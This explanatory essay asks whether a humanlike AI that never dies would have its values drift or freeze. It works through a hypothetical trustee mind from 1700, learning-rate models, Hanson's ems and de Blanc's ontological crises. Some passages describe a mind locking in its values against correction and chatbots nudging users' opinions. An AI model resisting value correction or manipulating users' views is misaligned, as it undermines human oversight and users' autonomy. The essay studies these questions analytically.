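# Value drift and ossification in a humanlike mind that lives indefinitely

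## What it would mean for an undying mind's values to drift or freeze

Human values change over a person's life and between generations, as older people die and younger ones, who grew up under different conditions, replace them. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI system that can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Such a system would not have to age or die. If it had human dispositions, its values might drift over the centuries or freeze. People who think about advanced AI disagree about which is more likely, partly because "drift" and "freezing" can each mean several things.

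Suppose that in 1700 someone had started a digital mind with human dispositions and the moral outlook of a decent adult of the time. It keeps its promises, gives to the poor and is loyal to its friends. Suppose it also regards slavery as an ordinary part of the world. It becomes a trustee of a large charity, where it decides whom the charity houses, employs and lends money to. It never grows old, nobody replaces it, and it is still making those decisions today.

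### Drift, revision and freezing in the 1700 mind

A *value* is a lasting disposition to treat something as worth pursuing, protecting or avoiding. It differs from a factual belief, such as a belief that enslaved workers are mostly content, and from a passing want, such as a wish to get through the afternoon's petitions quickly. The trustee's settled readiness to treat some people's freedom as not worth protecting is a value. An observer can easily confuse the three because they all affect the same decision. If the trustee had always hated cruelty, and a ship's surgeon convinced it that slave ships were cruel, it might stop lending to slave traders without any change in its values.

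Duelling raises the same difficulty. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) uses it to illustrate how the application of values shifts as society evolves. Men in past centuries fought duels because that was the fitting response to a threat to their honour, and many countries now forbid it. The disappearance of duelling does not show whether people came to care less about honour or still cared and found other ways to defend it.

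*Value revision* is a change in values that the earlier self would accept as a correct response to new facts or arguments. Suppose that in 1760 the trustee reads accounts by people who had escaped slavery, notices that it has no reason to deny them what it thinks it owes everyone else, and changes its mind. This is revision if the trustee of 1700 would have agreed after reading the same accounts and following the same argument.

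*Value drift* is a change in values that the earlier self did not choose and would not endorse if it knew the reasons for it. Suppose the trustee turned against slavery only because its correspondents had done so and it enjoyed their approval. The trustee of 1700 might well object that fashion is not a good reason to change its values. If so, the change was drift, even though the new view of slavery is right.

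Values can also drift without outside pressure. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes intrinsification, in which something that a mind first wanted as a means becomes an end. The trustee might begin by guarding the charity's money so that it can help the poor, and a century later refuse to spend it on them because guarding it has become the goal.

Both definitions depend on an imagined conversation with the earlier self, and it isn't obvious how that conversation should go. A one-page summary of modern morality might only make the trustee of 1700 indignant, while three centuries of patient reading could turn the earlier self into the later one, making its agreement worth very little. The definitions also don't say how far apart the two selves should be. Suppose that every ten years, the trustee's self of a decade before would have endorsed the changes since. After thirty-two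 such steps, the trustee of 1700 might still be appalled by the trustee of today. The change would count as revision when judged decade by decade, but as drift when judged over the whole period. Anybody who claims that a long-lived mind has drifted should therefore say how far back the comparison goes.

Forethought proposes some practical signs that new information has made an AI drift. The AI's wishes may plainly contradict what its original version clearly stated. A less informed version of the AI, after hearing a short, faithful summary, may be confident that the AI has broken a rule which that earlier version never wanted broken. Or the AI's verdict may depend on something it thinks should be irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

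In the slavery case, contradicting the original mind's words is a poor sign of drift. If the trustee had written in 1700 that the charity must always respect property in slaves, its later refusal to do so would count as drift, however good the argument behind it. Forethought grants that the answer depends on the goal in question, and if the trustee's deeper aim was to treat people justly, the written rule was a mistake in applying that aim. A better test is whether the mind reaches the same conclusion when it meets the arguments in a different order. One could give ten copies of the 1700 mind the same accounts of slavery, each in a different order. If all ten come to reject slavery, the arguments probably explain the change, but if only five do, much of the result depended on the luck of which accounts came first.

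Some researchers already measure value change in language models, and their definitions show how much the clause about endorsement matters. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), language models play personas in a simulated society, and a persona drifts if its value position over its whole conversation history differs from its position in the first two conversations. On the strict version of this measure, 1.9% of personas drifted when GPT-4o played them and 6.4% when Gemma-4-E4B did. The measure ignores what caused a change, so it would count the trustee's rejection of slavery as drift, and the percentages don't show how many personas had learned something.

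*BeliefShift* (2026) counts a user's change of opinion as revision if evidence caused it and as drift if a chatbot's repeated nudging did. Distinguishing by cause is closer to what matters in the 1700 case, though it is harder to say what would count as evidence for values.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for disempowerment in people's real use of language models, does not count a change of values as distortion if the user reflects on the AI's perspective and feels that the new view authentically represents their own values. This leaves the final judgment to the later self. Requiring reflection helps, but a mind manipulated thoroughly enough would also feel that its new values were its own, which is a good reason to keep the earlier self's judgment in the definition.

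A mind's values freeze, or *ossify*, when it loses the capacity to change them in response to good reasons from experience or argument. A trustee that reads the accounts of slavery, follows the argument against it, finds no fault in that argument and still lends to slave traders has ossified. Unchanged values alone are not evidence of ossification. If the trustee has believed since 1700 that promises are binding, it may simply never have been given a good reason to think otherwise.

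*Deliberate preservation* means taking steps to stop one's own values from changing. The trustee might refuse to read anything written against slavery, or restore itself every January from a copy saved in 1700. Forethought points out that even a value system that would prove incoherent on reflection could remain stable if its holder prevented that reflection. An ossified trustee, which could read arguments against slavery every day without changing its values, may make the same decisions for centuries as a self-preserving one. But someone might still change the self-preserving trustee's values by persuading it to read those arguments.

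Knowing whether the mind's values changed is therefore not enough to judge whether things went well. The trustee changes for the better if it comes to reject slavery, and for the worse if two centuries of authority over petitioners wear away its concern for telling them the truth. It is good that its respect for promises stays the same, but it would be a disaster if its tolerance of slavery did too, especially if minds like it held most of the power and brought about value lock-in (a point after which powerful actors are very unlikely to adopt values outside a much narrowed range). These are the judgments of people living now, whose own outlook may look as bad in 2300 as that of 1700 does today. Drift and revision, as defined, depend only on what the earlier self would accept, so they are easier to apply without first settling what is right. This also means that a wicked mind can become decent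 through drift.

### What a humanlike AGI would be

A *humanlike AGI* is an AGI that learns as a human brain does and has drives modelled on human ones. Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has worked out one account of such a system. *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety: Two Subsystems* (revised 2026) divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch and a part that steers the learning.

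The learning part makes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex. Its adjustable connections start out random, so at first it produces useless outputs such as twitches. The steering part is mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Its circuits were built in by evolution, and one of their jobs is to send the learning part a reward signal when, for instance, a hungry animal eats. Byrnes uses this to explain why humans and squirrels have such different interests even though their cortexes run roughly similar learning algorithms. The squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts in autumn, while the human's rewards high social status.

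*Innate drives* are these built-in sources of reward, which exist before learning and are much cruder than anything a person would call a value. Wanting to get out of debt, Byrnes's example, is an explicit goal that grows out of innate drives and a great deal of learned content about money and creditors. *Learned values* are what a mind comes to care about through experience, trained in part by its drives. On this picture, the 1700 mind has something like sympathy and a liking for approval, but no drive for or against slavery. Its tolerance of slavery is what sympathy and the liking for approval produced among the people around it.

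Drives are still necessary. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes writes that if the reward in MuZero, a reinforcement learning program, were always zero, the program would produce random outputs forever and never start fighting for justice.

Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* praises Byrnes's theory as a remarkable synthesis, but Byrnes expects strong disagreement from most evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think the cortex contains specialised modules from the start. If they are right, a faithful copy of human nature would start with more of its content in place, and experience might have less to rewrite.

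An AGI also would not be humanlike by default. Byrnes thinks that general intelligence does not require social instincts such as guilt and loyalty, and that an AGI will lack them unless researchers find out how they work and persuade developers to include them. Even an AGI with a good copy of these instincts might behave unlike a person. Byrnes observes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that human instincts have so far always operated in a human body and a human culture, and at human speed.

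### What such a mind would lack and gain

The trustee has no body that ages, so it goes through no adolescence or decline unless its designers imitate them. Its hardware wears out, but somebody can move the software to a new machine. Because it does not die, no successor who grew up in a different century takes over the charity. This removes some ordinary causes of value change. Forethought lists four for humans: altered biological conditions such as starvation, ageing, social pressure, and new information or arguments. Hunger and ageing mostly don't apply to a digital mind. New information and arguments still do, as does social pressure if the mind still likes approval, and they can now keep changing its values indefinitely.

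In return, the trustee gains abilities that no person has. It can be copied, for example, and *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* counts fast and exact reproduction among the most basic features of software. Copying can change the values of a population of minds even if no member's values change. If the trustees most eager to multiply make the most copies, that eagerness will spread. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, suggested that cheap replication of uploads, which are software models of particular human brains, might again make Darwinian evolution a powerful force on human values.

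A digital mind can also edit itself. Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* lists being able to modify one's own motivational system among the advantages such a mind would have over humans. A person who wants to care less about status can only try, but the trustee might be able to reduce that drive directly.

Then there are saved states. A copy of the trustee from 1700 can sit in storage, and error-correcting codes can keep it intact for as long as somebody maintains the machines. That makes the imagined conversation with the earlier self a real one: wake the old copy, show it what the running trustee now does, and ask. No human being can put the question to the person they were at twenty. (The procedure has a moral cost, and Forethought warns that frequently resetting human minds would raise severe ethical problems.)

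Error correction protects the stored copy but does much less for the running one, because values can change even when the machine processes its data correctly. According to Forethought, human values seem to be spread across many heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought, not stored separately where learning can't change them. In a mind like that, learning anything about the world might shift a value slightly.

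The last gain is speed, which matters because a faster mind fits more *subjective time*, or time measured by how much a mind has experienced, into each calendar year. Byrnes mentions in passing an AGI that thinks 100 times faster than he does. In ten calendar years, it would live through 1,000 subjective years, which is nearly seventeen adult lives of sixty years each. If the trustee had run at that speed since 1700, it would now have more than 32,000 years of experience.

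Human society would not speed up to match, so the fast trustee would see less than four days of human events in each of its subjective years. The rest of its experience would have to come from its own thinking or from other fast minds, and that experience alone might change it. Byrnes suspects that rigorous armchair thought about philosophy can by itself severely disturb the concepts in which a mind's values are framed. A claim that the trustee's values would change slowly should therefore specify calendar years or years of experience, because change that takes a century of experience would take this trustee one calendar year.

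### Four views, and no example

There are four main views of what would happen to such a mind. The first is that its values would harden, because each new experience would change them less as the mind learned more. The second is that they would drift unpredictably, because small changes would add up over centuries with nothing to reverse them. The third is that inborn drives would keep its values within bounds by continuing to reward some ways of living and punish others. The fourth is that the mind would see the danger of drift and deliberately lock in its values. That is one option in what Byrnes calls the value drift dilemma, the choice between locking in today's values and leaving them free to become anything.

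These views are partly compatible. The trustee's values could drift for two hundred years before it became frightened and fixed them as they were, or its view of slavery could become fixed while its taste in friends kept changing.

No mind of this kind exists, so all the evidence is indirect. Today's language models are a poor stand-in, at least if Byrnes is right that their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitation and that we cannot extrapolate from them to a brain-like system that learns through reward. Humans have the right drives, but each life gives us a century of evidence at most, and in old age the effects of long experience are hard to separate from those of a failing body. Societies leave much longer records, but they replace all their members every hundred years or so, which would not happen to the trustee.

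## The view that its values would harden with experience

People often expect the old to be set in their ways, and a failing brain is one possible explanation. The trustee has no ageing brain, so anyone who expects its values to harden needs an explanation that applies to a healthy mind. One possibility is that a mind that has already seen a great deal should learn little from each new experience. Another is that trying new things is most useful early on. A third is that a mind's existing values affect what it does and whom it meets, and so what it can learn.

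### How much one more year should count

Suppose that the trustee wants to know what share of poor families repay their loans. It starts in 1700 with a guess, and each year's loans give it one noisy reading of the true share. The *learning rate* is how far one new experience moves what a mind already holds. Here it is the fraction K of the gap between the old estimate and the new reading that the trustee closes each year:

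new estimate = old estimate + K × (reading − old estimate)

*A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility* (Piray and Daw, 2021) starts from the Kalman filter, which gives the statistically optimal K for data of this kind. The filter sets K = P/(P + r), where P is the variance of the trustee's estimate before the reading (a measure of how unsure the trustee is) and r is the variance of the noise in a reading. After the reading, the variance of the estimate falls to (1 − K)P.

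If the first guess is as uncertain as one reading (P = r), K is 1/2 in the first year and the uncertainty falls to r/2. In the second year, K is 1/3 and the uncertainty falls to r/3. In year n, K is 1/(n + 1), because the estimate is a plain average of the first guess and n readings. The weight on the newest reading is 4.8% in year 20 and 0.33% in year 300.

Such a mind would be very slow to adapt. If the share of families who repay had held steady for 300 years and then changed permanently, the trustee would need another 301 years to move its estimate halfway to the new level.

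But averaging everything is the right method only if the true share never changes. Suppose instead that it shifts a little each year, at random, with variance q. The trustee's uncertainty now grows by q between readings, and each reading removes KP of it. The two balance when KP = q, or P = q/K. The formula for K can also be written as P = Kr/(1 − K), and setting the two expressions for P equal gives

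K²/(1 − K) = q/r

If the yearly movement has only a hundredth of the variance of the noise, q/r is 0.01 and K settles at about 9.5%.

| Year | Weight on the new reading if the true share is fixed | Weight if it moves, with q/r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 18.1% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 9.8% |
| 60 | 1.6% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0.33% | 9.5% |

After a lasting change, this second trustee would get halfway to the new level in about seven years, whether it was 60 years old or 3,000. According to *Uncertainty–guided learning with scaled prediction errors in the basal ganglia*, a Kalman filter that has settled like this is equivalent to simple reward learning at a fixed rate. The learner's initial uncertainty affects only its early learning rate. Its long-run rate, according to *Uncertainty-driven regulation of learning and exploration in adolescents*, depends on how much the learner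 assumes the level moves relative to the noise.

Hardening therefore follows only if the mind assumes the world is settled, which it could do by mistake. Piray and Daw point out that a surprising result may be noise, which should lower the learning rate, or a sign of change, which should raise it. If the trustee treats every surprise as noise, it will learn less and less.

A learner can also estimate how much its environment is changing as it learns, and *A simple model for learning in volatile environments* describes an algorithm for this. A trustee that learned this way might become slower to change its values during a calm century and quicker during a turbulent one. Its errors would be worst just after a long calm, before it noticed that conditions were changing again.

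If the trustee ran 100 times faster and got 100 equally noisy readings a year, the world would move only a hundredth as much between readings, so K would settle at about 1%. Somebody watching it handle a single petition might call it rigid, but over a calendar year it would close about 63% of the gap to a new level, compared with 9.5% for the slow trustee.

### Whether values are learned like this

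The trustee can check at the end of the year whether loans were repaid, but no similar check shows how much a person's freedom is worth, so it isn't obvious that any of this arithmetic applies to values.

Experience might harden a mind's values through reward. On Byrnes's account, innate drives train learned values, so a mind could estimate from experience how satisfying it is to keep promises or to please a petitioner. But much of that satisfaction comes from other people's approval, and what they approve of changes from one century to the next. A mind that noticed this would keep its learning rate high.

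The trustee might instead treat the moral opinions of people it respects as noisy readings of the moral truth. If it also thinks that moral truth never changes, it should model that truth as a fixed quantity, and its learning rate should fall year after year. This is probably the best case for thinking that evidence alone would harden its values, and it implies that believing in timeless morality would help make them rigid.

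The argument fails if the opinions share their errors. The trustee's neighbours in 1700 mostly thought slavery ordinary for the same reasons, so hearing it from a thousandth neighbour added almost no evidence. If the neighbours all share a single error with the same variance as the trustee's first guess, their opinions together are worth at most one independent opinion, however many neighbours there are. If the trustee now reads a former slave whose errors are independent and of the same size, it should move about a third of the way towards the new opinion, however many centuries it has spent listening to the neighbours.

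The arithmetic fits arguments even less well. When the trustee hears the argument against slavery in 1760, it would be absurd to give it a weight of 1.6% because this is the trustee's sixtieth year. A sound argument can show that the trustee misunderstood all its earlier readings, so it shouldn't be treated as one more noisy reading.

A low learning rate is also different from ossification. A mind with three centuries of good evidence about a stable matter is right to give each new year little weight. It would have ossified if it could no longer raise the rate when conditions changed. Artificial neural networks can lose some of their ability to learn after long training. This is closer to ossification, but it is a fault in the learner and does not support the claim that a well-made mind ought to harden.

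### Exploring first and settling later

A mind also has to choose what to try. Someone picking a restaurant can return to an old favourite for a good meal but learn nothing new, or try an unknown place that may be worse or better. Computer scientists call this the trade-off between exploiting and exploring. Gopnik (2020), in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, argues that the long human childhood evolved to resolve this trade-off by letting children explore while adults feed and protect them, then use what they found later in life.

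She gives two reasons for exploring first. A learner knows least at the start, so new information is worth most then. And if time is limited, each year leaves fewer chances to use a discovery. An 80-year-old has less reason to learn the violin than a 20-year-old does.

The same order helps in a search among ideas. Imagine a landscape in which higher ground stands for a better set of beliefs. A learner that takes only small uphill steps may end up on top of a small hill, unable to reach a mountain because every path there begins by going down. Simulated annealing, a method named after the heating and slow cooling of metal, starts with large random jumps and gradually makes them smaller. The large jumps give the learner a chance of finding the mountain, and the smaller ones let it settle there.

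The trustee's outlook of 1700 might be one that any single change would seem to make worse, even though a better outlook exists. If the trustee stopped lending to slave traders but still thought of slaves as property, it would lose income and friends for a reason it could not explain to itself. To reach a better outlook, it would have to change several convictions at once, which a cautious mind never tries.

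Gopnik's experiments suggest that adults search more narrowly than young children. In one, a box lit up when certain blocks were on it. Participants saw evidence either that single blocks worked or that only combinations did, and then had to activate the box with new blocks. Adults did as well as children when the evidence favoured single blocks, but children did substantially better when it favoured combinations, which both groups had thought less likely beforehand.

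She suggests that as people grow older, their general assumptions gain support and become harder to overturn, even while they go on revising the details. Her own example, which is close to a value, is marriage. She writes that she thinks of it as heterosexual, with gay marriage as an added exception, while for her preschool grandchildren gender is irrelevant to it. The trustee could likewise admit one free black merchant after another as an exception without ever changing its view of who counts.

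It is much less clear that a mind that lives indefinitely should keep settling down. Its life has no fixed end, so the time it has left to use a discovery doesn't shrink. Even children seem to take the time ahead into account. In *Childhood unpredictability and the development of exploration*, they explored more in games with a longer horizon, though the evidence for the difference was modest (P = 0.02, and 0.04 in a replication). The trustee's growing knowledge would still be a reason to explore less, but that knowledge goes out of date if the world changes. Gopnik herself says that exploration is more valuable where conditions are varied and complex.

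She does give one reason unrelated to death for a learner to settle, since it needs a solution stable enough to act on. The trustee has petitions to answer every day, and nobody supports it while it plays, so its job might narrow its search more than its age does. It could avoid this by dividing the work between copies, as honeybees divide theirs between scouts and workers. One copy could run the charity while another spent fifty years among people who thought the charity wicked.

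The experiments also don't show a steady decline with experience. Gopnik and her colleagues found that adolescents, despite their greater experience, were more willing than seven-year-olds to infer an unlikely explanation of other people's behaviour, and were as flexible as preschoolers. *Novelty and uncertainty differentially drive exploration across development*, a later paper, says it is unclear what causes the shift towards exploiting. If the cause is a timetable of brain development, the trustee's designers could leave it out, or let the trustee return to adolescence every century. Comparing four-year-olds with adults also gives little evidence about how a mind would change between year 40 and year 340.

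### Habits, promises and company

A mind can also stop learning because it never meets anything that would change it. Gopnik describes an experiment in which blocks brought rewards or penalties depending on their combination of colour and pattern. Black striped blocks brought penalties, for example, while black spotted ones brought rewards. After one bad result, adults tended to assume that a single feature was to blame and to avoid every block that had it, so they never saw the evidence that would have corrected them. Psychologists call this a learning trap. Preschoolers kept trying all the blocks despite the penalties and learned the rule.

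The trustee could easily fall into one. If it believes that freed slaves make unreliable tenants, it will house none, so its records will contain no examples of reliable ones. Habit makes this worse, because a trustee that has refused such applicants for eighty years may no longer notice that it is making a decision. Commitments also make it worse, because the trustee may have signed long loans to planters and promised donors that it would respect their property, and it believes that breaking a promise is wrong. It also appoints the clerks who write its reports, and will probably choose people whose judgment it trusts, which often means people who agree with it.

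This seems a more realistic route to hardening than the shrinking learning rate, because the mind only has to act on its values, as every mind does, rather than think that the world is settled. Power strengthens the effect, since a rich trustee can arrange its surroundings to suit its opinions in a way few people can.

It is also easier to reverse, because a mind that avoids evidence may still be able to learn from it. In the moving-world model with q/r = 0.01, a trustee that made no loans to freed slaves for a century should have become very unsure how they would behave, and should give its first new reading a weight of about 52%. One housing officer who ignored the rule might be enough to change its view. The trustee's human companions also die, so every generation it has to choose new clerks from people who grew up with other ideas. A circle of immortal friends who liked each other as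 they were would be much harder to change.

### Hanson's ageing emulations

The economist Robin Hanson applies the idea of hardening to digital minds in *The Age of Em* (2016), his forecast of a world run by "ems", or emulations. He had called them uploads when he wrote about them in 1994. Ems don't deteriorate biologically, but Hanson still expects them to grow less flexible with subjective experience. They would train widely when young, be most productive at a subjective age of perhaps 40 or more, and keep working for subjective decades or even centuries. Eventually their thinking would become too inflexible for them to compete. They would then retire to slower speeds, and younger ems, including younger copies of themselves, would take their jobs.

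Hanson bases this view partly on how people age. They tend to rely more on accumulated knowledge and less on the ability to handle unfamiliar problems. He also draws on other complex systems, such as large computer programs, which usually get harder to change as programmers adapt them to one set of uses, because each addition depends on earlier ones. He thinks a mind that has adapted closely to its circumstances would also struggle to adapt to new ones.

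The comparison with software gives some reason to think that values would harden even in a world that keeps changing. After three centuries, the trustee's views on property, inheritance, trade and the good name of its founders might depend on its tolerance of slavery. Even if it saw a good reason to give up that tolerance, it might not manage to rework all the views that depended on it. But programmers sometimes rewrite old programs, and a digital mind with saved states could try a large change on a copy first.

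However, Hanson is mainly concerned with how well ems do their jobs, and a worker can get worse at learning new tools while still changing their mind about religion. An em would also have to retire as soon as a younger one did the work slightly better, which could happen long before the older em's values stopped changing. Hanson doesn't claim much certainty for his overall forecast. In an interview in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Fitch reminds him that he puts the odds of it being completely accurate at less than one in a thousand.

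### Boredom, or becoming somebody else

If the trustee's character did become fixed, it might not be able to keep caring about the same things for ever. The philosopher Bernard Williams raised this worry in "The Makropulos Case" (1973), named after a play by Karel Čapek. By Williams's account, an elixir has kept the play's heroine, Elina Makropulos, at the age of 42 for 300 years. She has become bored, cold and indifferent, and she dies after refusing to take the elixir again.

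In his explanation, Williams distinguishes two kinds of desire. A conditional desire, such as the usual desire for food or medicine, matters to someone only if they will go on living. A categorical desire, such as the desire to finish a novel or see one's children grow up, gives them a reason to go on living. Williams thinks Elina's categorical desires ran out because everything that could make sense to a woman of her character had already happened to her.

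Pereira and Timmerman (2020), in *The (un)desirability of immortality*, set out the argument in steps. Given enough time, people satisfy every categorical desire or lose interest in it. If their character stays fixed after that, they become intolerably bored and have no reason to go on living. They could avoid boredom by acquiring new desires, but this would make them so different that their present selves have no reason to want that future either.

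Williams assumes a settled character in the first half of this dilemma, so Elina's story is not evidence that minds harden. It does suggest that hardening could eventually cause a mind to lose the values it had fixed. The trustee might keep the same character through a thousand years of petitions and then stop caring whether the poor have houses, without adopting any rival values.

John Martin Fischer has long argued that boredom of this kind isn't inevitable. In *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994) he separates self-exhausting pleasures from repeatable ones. Somebody who climbs Mount Whitney to overcome a fear of heights may be deeply satisfied and never want to climb it again. Good food, sex and music are repeatable because people can enjoy them fully and want them again later, if they space them out. Fischer also sees no reason why an endless life must consist of one activity that never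 gets dull, or why it must be free of boredom, since ordinary lives contain long dull stretches and are still worth living.

Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, add projects focused on the world outside oneself. New diseases will keep appearing, so a doctor need never run out of work, and people will write new novels faster than anyone can finish the old ones. They accuse their opponents of picturing the world as a library with a fixed stock of books. One of those opponents, Shelly Kagan, had argued in 2012 that once you have seen enough art, even an unseen painting would no longer be new in a way that engages you. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin answer that people look at paintings and keep friends for more than new information.

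The trustee seems well placed on this account, since there will always be new families who need houses. Pereira and Timmerman take another reply from Christopher Belshaw, which is that people forget, so an immortal could enjoy the same play again. This reply helps the trustee less, because a digital mind with a perfect memory would not forget unless it erased something.

Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's view, on which some people with special psychological features might enjoy an immortal life but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. A developer could avoid betting on a single mind by running a thousand slightly different copies of a trustee and keeping the ones that still cared after a subjective millennium. The minds it kept would be unusual, and their values might be too.

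The remaining possibility is that the mind escapes boredom by changing. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin doubt that staying the same person requires a stable set of desires. Sophie-Grace Chappell, whom Pereira and Timmerman discuss, compares a life's projects to the threads of a rope, which overlap although none runs the whole length. Marya Schechtman objects that a person can lose their identity slowly as well as quickly, and Pereira and Timmerman imagine somebody gradually becoming a political extremist. On the other side, David Benatar points out that small children grow into adults whose concerns would baffle them, and nobody concludes that a child has no reason to grow up.

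Pereira and Timmerman borrow a case from Jeff McMahan in which a young patient can gain about sixty years of life from a drug that will also replace their tastes, friends and plans. The drug gives the patient no reason to prefer the new tastes, so the change is drift, and many people would hesitate to accept it. The trustee's rejection of slavery could alter its life just as much, but it would be revision if it came about through arguments that the trustee of 1700 would have accepted. That earlier trustee would then have good reason to want to live the later life.

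## The view that its values would wander unpredictably

A mind that never hardens stays open to bad influences as well as good ones. The philosopher William MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* that AGI could hold one set of values indefinitely, partly because people can copy software exactly and move it to new machines, so it need never die. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), Hanson replied that immortality is far from enough to keep values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. People also change their values within one lifetime. Software "consistently rots", in Hanson's words, and its behavior often changes even though it doesn't age.

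These examples show that immortality doesn't guarantee stable values, but they are weaker evidence that an undying mind would wander. The inhabitants of an 800-year-old city have been replaced many times, while the trustee remains the same individual. Software that nobody edits keeps its original instructions, and it stops working properly because the things around it change. Many old programs stored the year as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 some of them followed their instructions correctly and treated the year as 1900. Individual people are the closest comparison, but their bodies also age. Hanson gives no figures for how far or how fast any of these things change, so the case for drift needs some process that would change the values of a healthy mind with no successors.

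### What would still push on the trustee

Forethought gives four causes of value change in people: bodily condition, age, social pressure, and new information or arguments. It suspects that people's values respond to these because this was useful to our ancestors. People pursue rough goals that tended to lead to reproductive success instead of pursuing it directly, and the best rough goals for a starving person or a teenager differ from those for a well-fed adult. Developers who understood how an AGI's goals formed could therefore remove some of these causes. They would have less freedom with a humanlike AGI, because its drives are supposed to resemble ours.

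Bodily condition and age would mostly stop affecting the trustee. But if its designers gave it a drive modelled on hunger, they would have to choose what triggers it. If they chose a shortage of electricity, for example, the trustee might become less generous when it was low on power.

Social pressure would still shape the trustee's values. Byrnes thinks that much of human morality comes from what he calls Approval Reward, an innate reward for believing that someone you like or admire thinks well of you. His example in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* is a man named Bob whose friends and favourite celebrities all admire wine connoisseurs. Bob takes up wine because talking about it pleases them, and eventually becomes proud of being a connoisseur even when he is alone. The trustee could become proud of its thrift or its piety in the same way. But the people it admires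 die, and their successors admire other things, so over three centuries it might gain and lose a dozen such sources of pride.

Power could also weaken social pressure. Byrnes presents an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist says that people start behaving badly or irrationally when they lose social contact or have unchecked power over others. The optimist answers that Lee Kuan Yew had plenty of power for 30 years and stayed fairly sane and humble. Byrnes concludes that some motives, such as pride in one's own honesty, can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the mind acquires them in the right way.

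New information and arguments would keep coming as long as there was something left to learn. Forethought suggests that the world's values might settle by default if several conditions held together, including that people stopped dying and no major technologies were left to invent. The trustee has already lived through the arrival of steam power, photography and the internet, and the world is still far from running out of major technologies to invent.

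### How learning a fact can move a value

The trustee will learn some good arguments that change its values, which is revision rather than drift. The case for drift depends more on the trustee learning facts that are unrelated to values but change its values anyway.

Suppose that in its first years the trustee develops a sense of who is respectable, based on dress, speech, trade and many other signs. It uses this sense to predict who will repay a loan, but the sense also affects whom it feels sorry for. In 1720 a financial crash ruins many small merchants, who stop repaying their loans. The trustee correctly learns that small merchants are a worse risk than it had thought, and they now strike it as a little less respectable. When a merchant's widow asks for a house the following spring, the trustee feels less sympathy for her than it would have in 1719.

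The trustee's memory contains no errors, and its forecasts have improved. But the adjustment that improved them also changed what it cares about, because it was using the same concept to make forecasts and to decide whom to sympathize with. Nobody has argued that merchants' widows deserve less sympathy, and the trustee of 1719 would probably say that loan losses are no reason to pity anyone less. The change is therefore drift, and error correction can't prevent it.

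A single shift of this kind is small. To see how such shifts add up, put the trustee's preference for mercy over good order on a 100-point scale. Suppose that each year's learning moves it by a random amount with standard deviation s, and that nothing pulls it back. After n years, the standard deviation of the total change is

s × √n

If s is one point, that comes to 10 points after a century and about 18 points today. If the trustee had run 100 times faster and each year of experience had moved it just as much, the figure would be about 180 points, which is more than the whole scale. Its position in 1700 would then no longer help predict its position now.

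A mind also has many values, which makes it less likely to drift back to its original ones by chance. A simple random walk on a line or a two-dimensional grid is certain to return to its starting point eventually. On a three-dimensional grid the chance is only about 34%, and it keeps falling as the number of dimensions rises.

The result depends on the size of s, which nobody has measured for such a mind. If s were a hundredth of a point, the trustee would have moved by less than a fifth of a point since 1700. Forethought, which describes the mechanism, also thinks it plausible that drift would be exceptionally rare. The result depends just as much on the assumption that nothing pulls the value back, and a humanlike mind has inborn drives that might.

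A designer might also try to separate an AGI's values from the rest of its thinking, for example by writing them as an explicit function that learning can't alter. Hanson says there are many good reasons to doubt that AGIs will have this "value modularity". Forethought leaves the question open for AGI in general, but humans don't seem to have modular values, and a humanlike AGI learns as humans do.

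### When the concepts stop fitting the world

Even a value that nobody altered would depend on concepts that learning can replace. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) considered an agent whose goal refers to the things in its model of the world, or ontology. If the agent adopts a better model that doesn't contain those things, its goal may no longer be well defined, which de Blanc called an ontological crisis. For example, an agent that learned classical physics might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not fundamental, or don't appear at all, it has to work out what its goal means in the new model.

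In De Blanc's simpler worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

To translate the goal, de Blanc's program looks for two tables, one that matches each cell in the new model to cells in the old one and one that does the reverse. It scores a pair of tables by how well each model, translated through them, reproduces the other's predictions about where a step leads and what the agent will see. In the best pair it found, the middle cell of the new corridor matched the second and third cells of the old one about equally, and every other cell had a single match. The same table can translate the goal of standing in the second cell from the left, which de Blanc didn't consider.

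| Cell in the new model | Matching cell in the old model | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the second cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The translation preserves the goal of standing at the right end. With the other goal, the agent now half-values a cell it didn't know existed, and nobody chose that value. The search also found several solutions, depending on its random starting point, and de Blanc reports the best of ten runs. An agent that searched only once might have adopted another translation and pursued a different goal from then on. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

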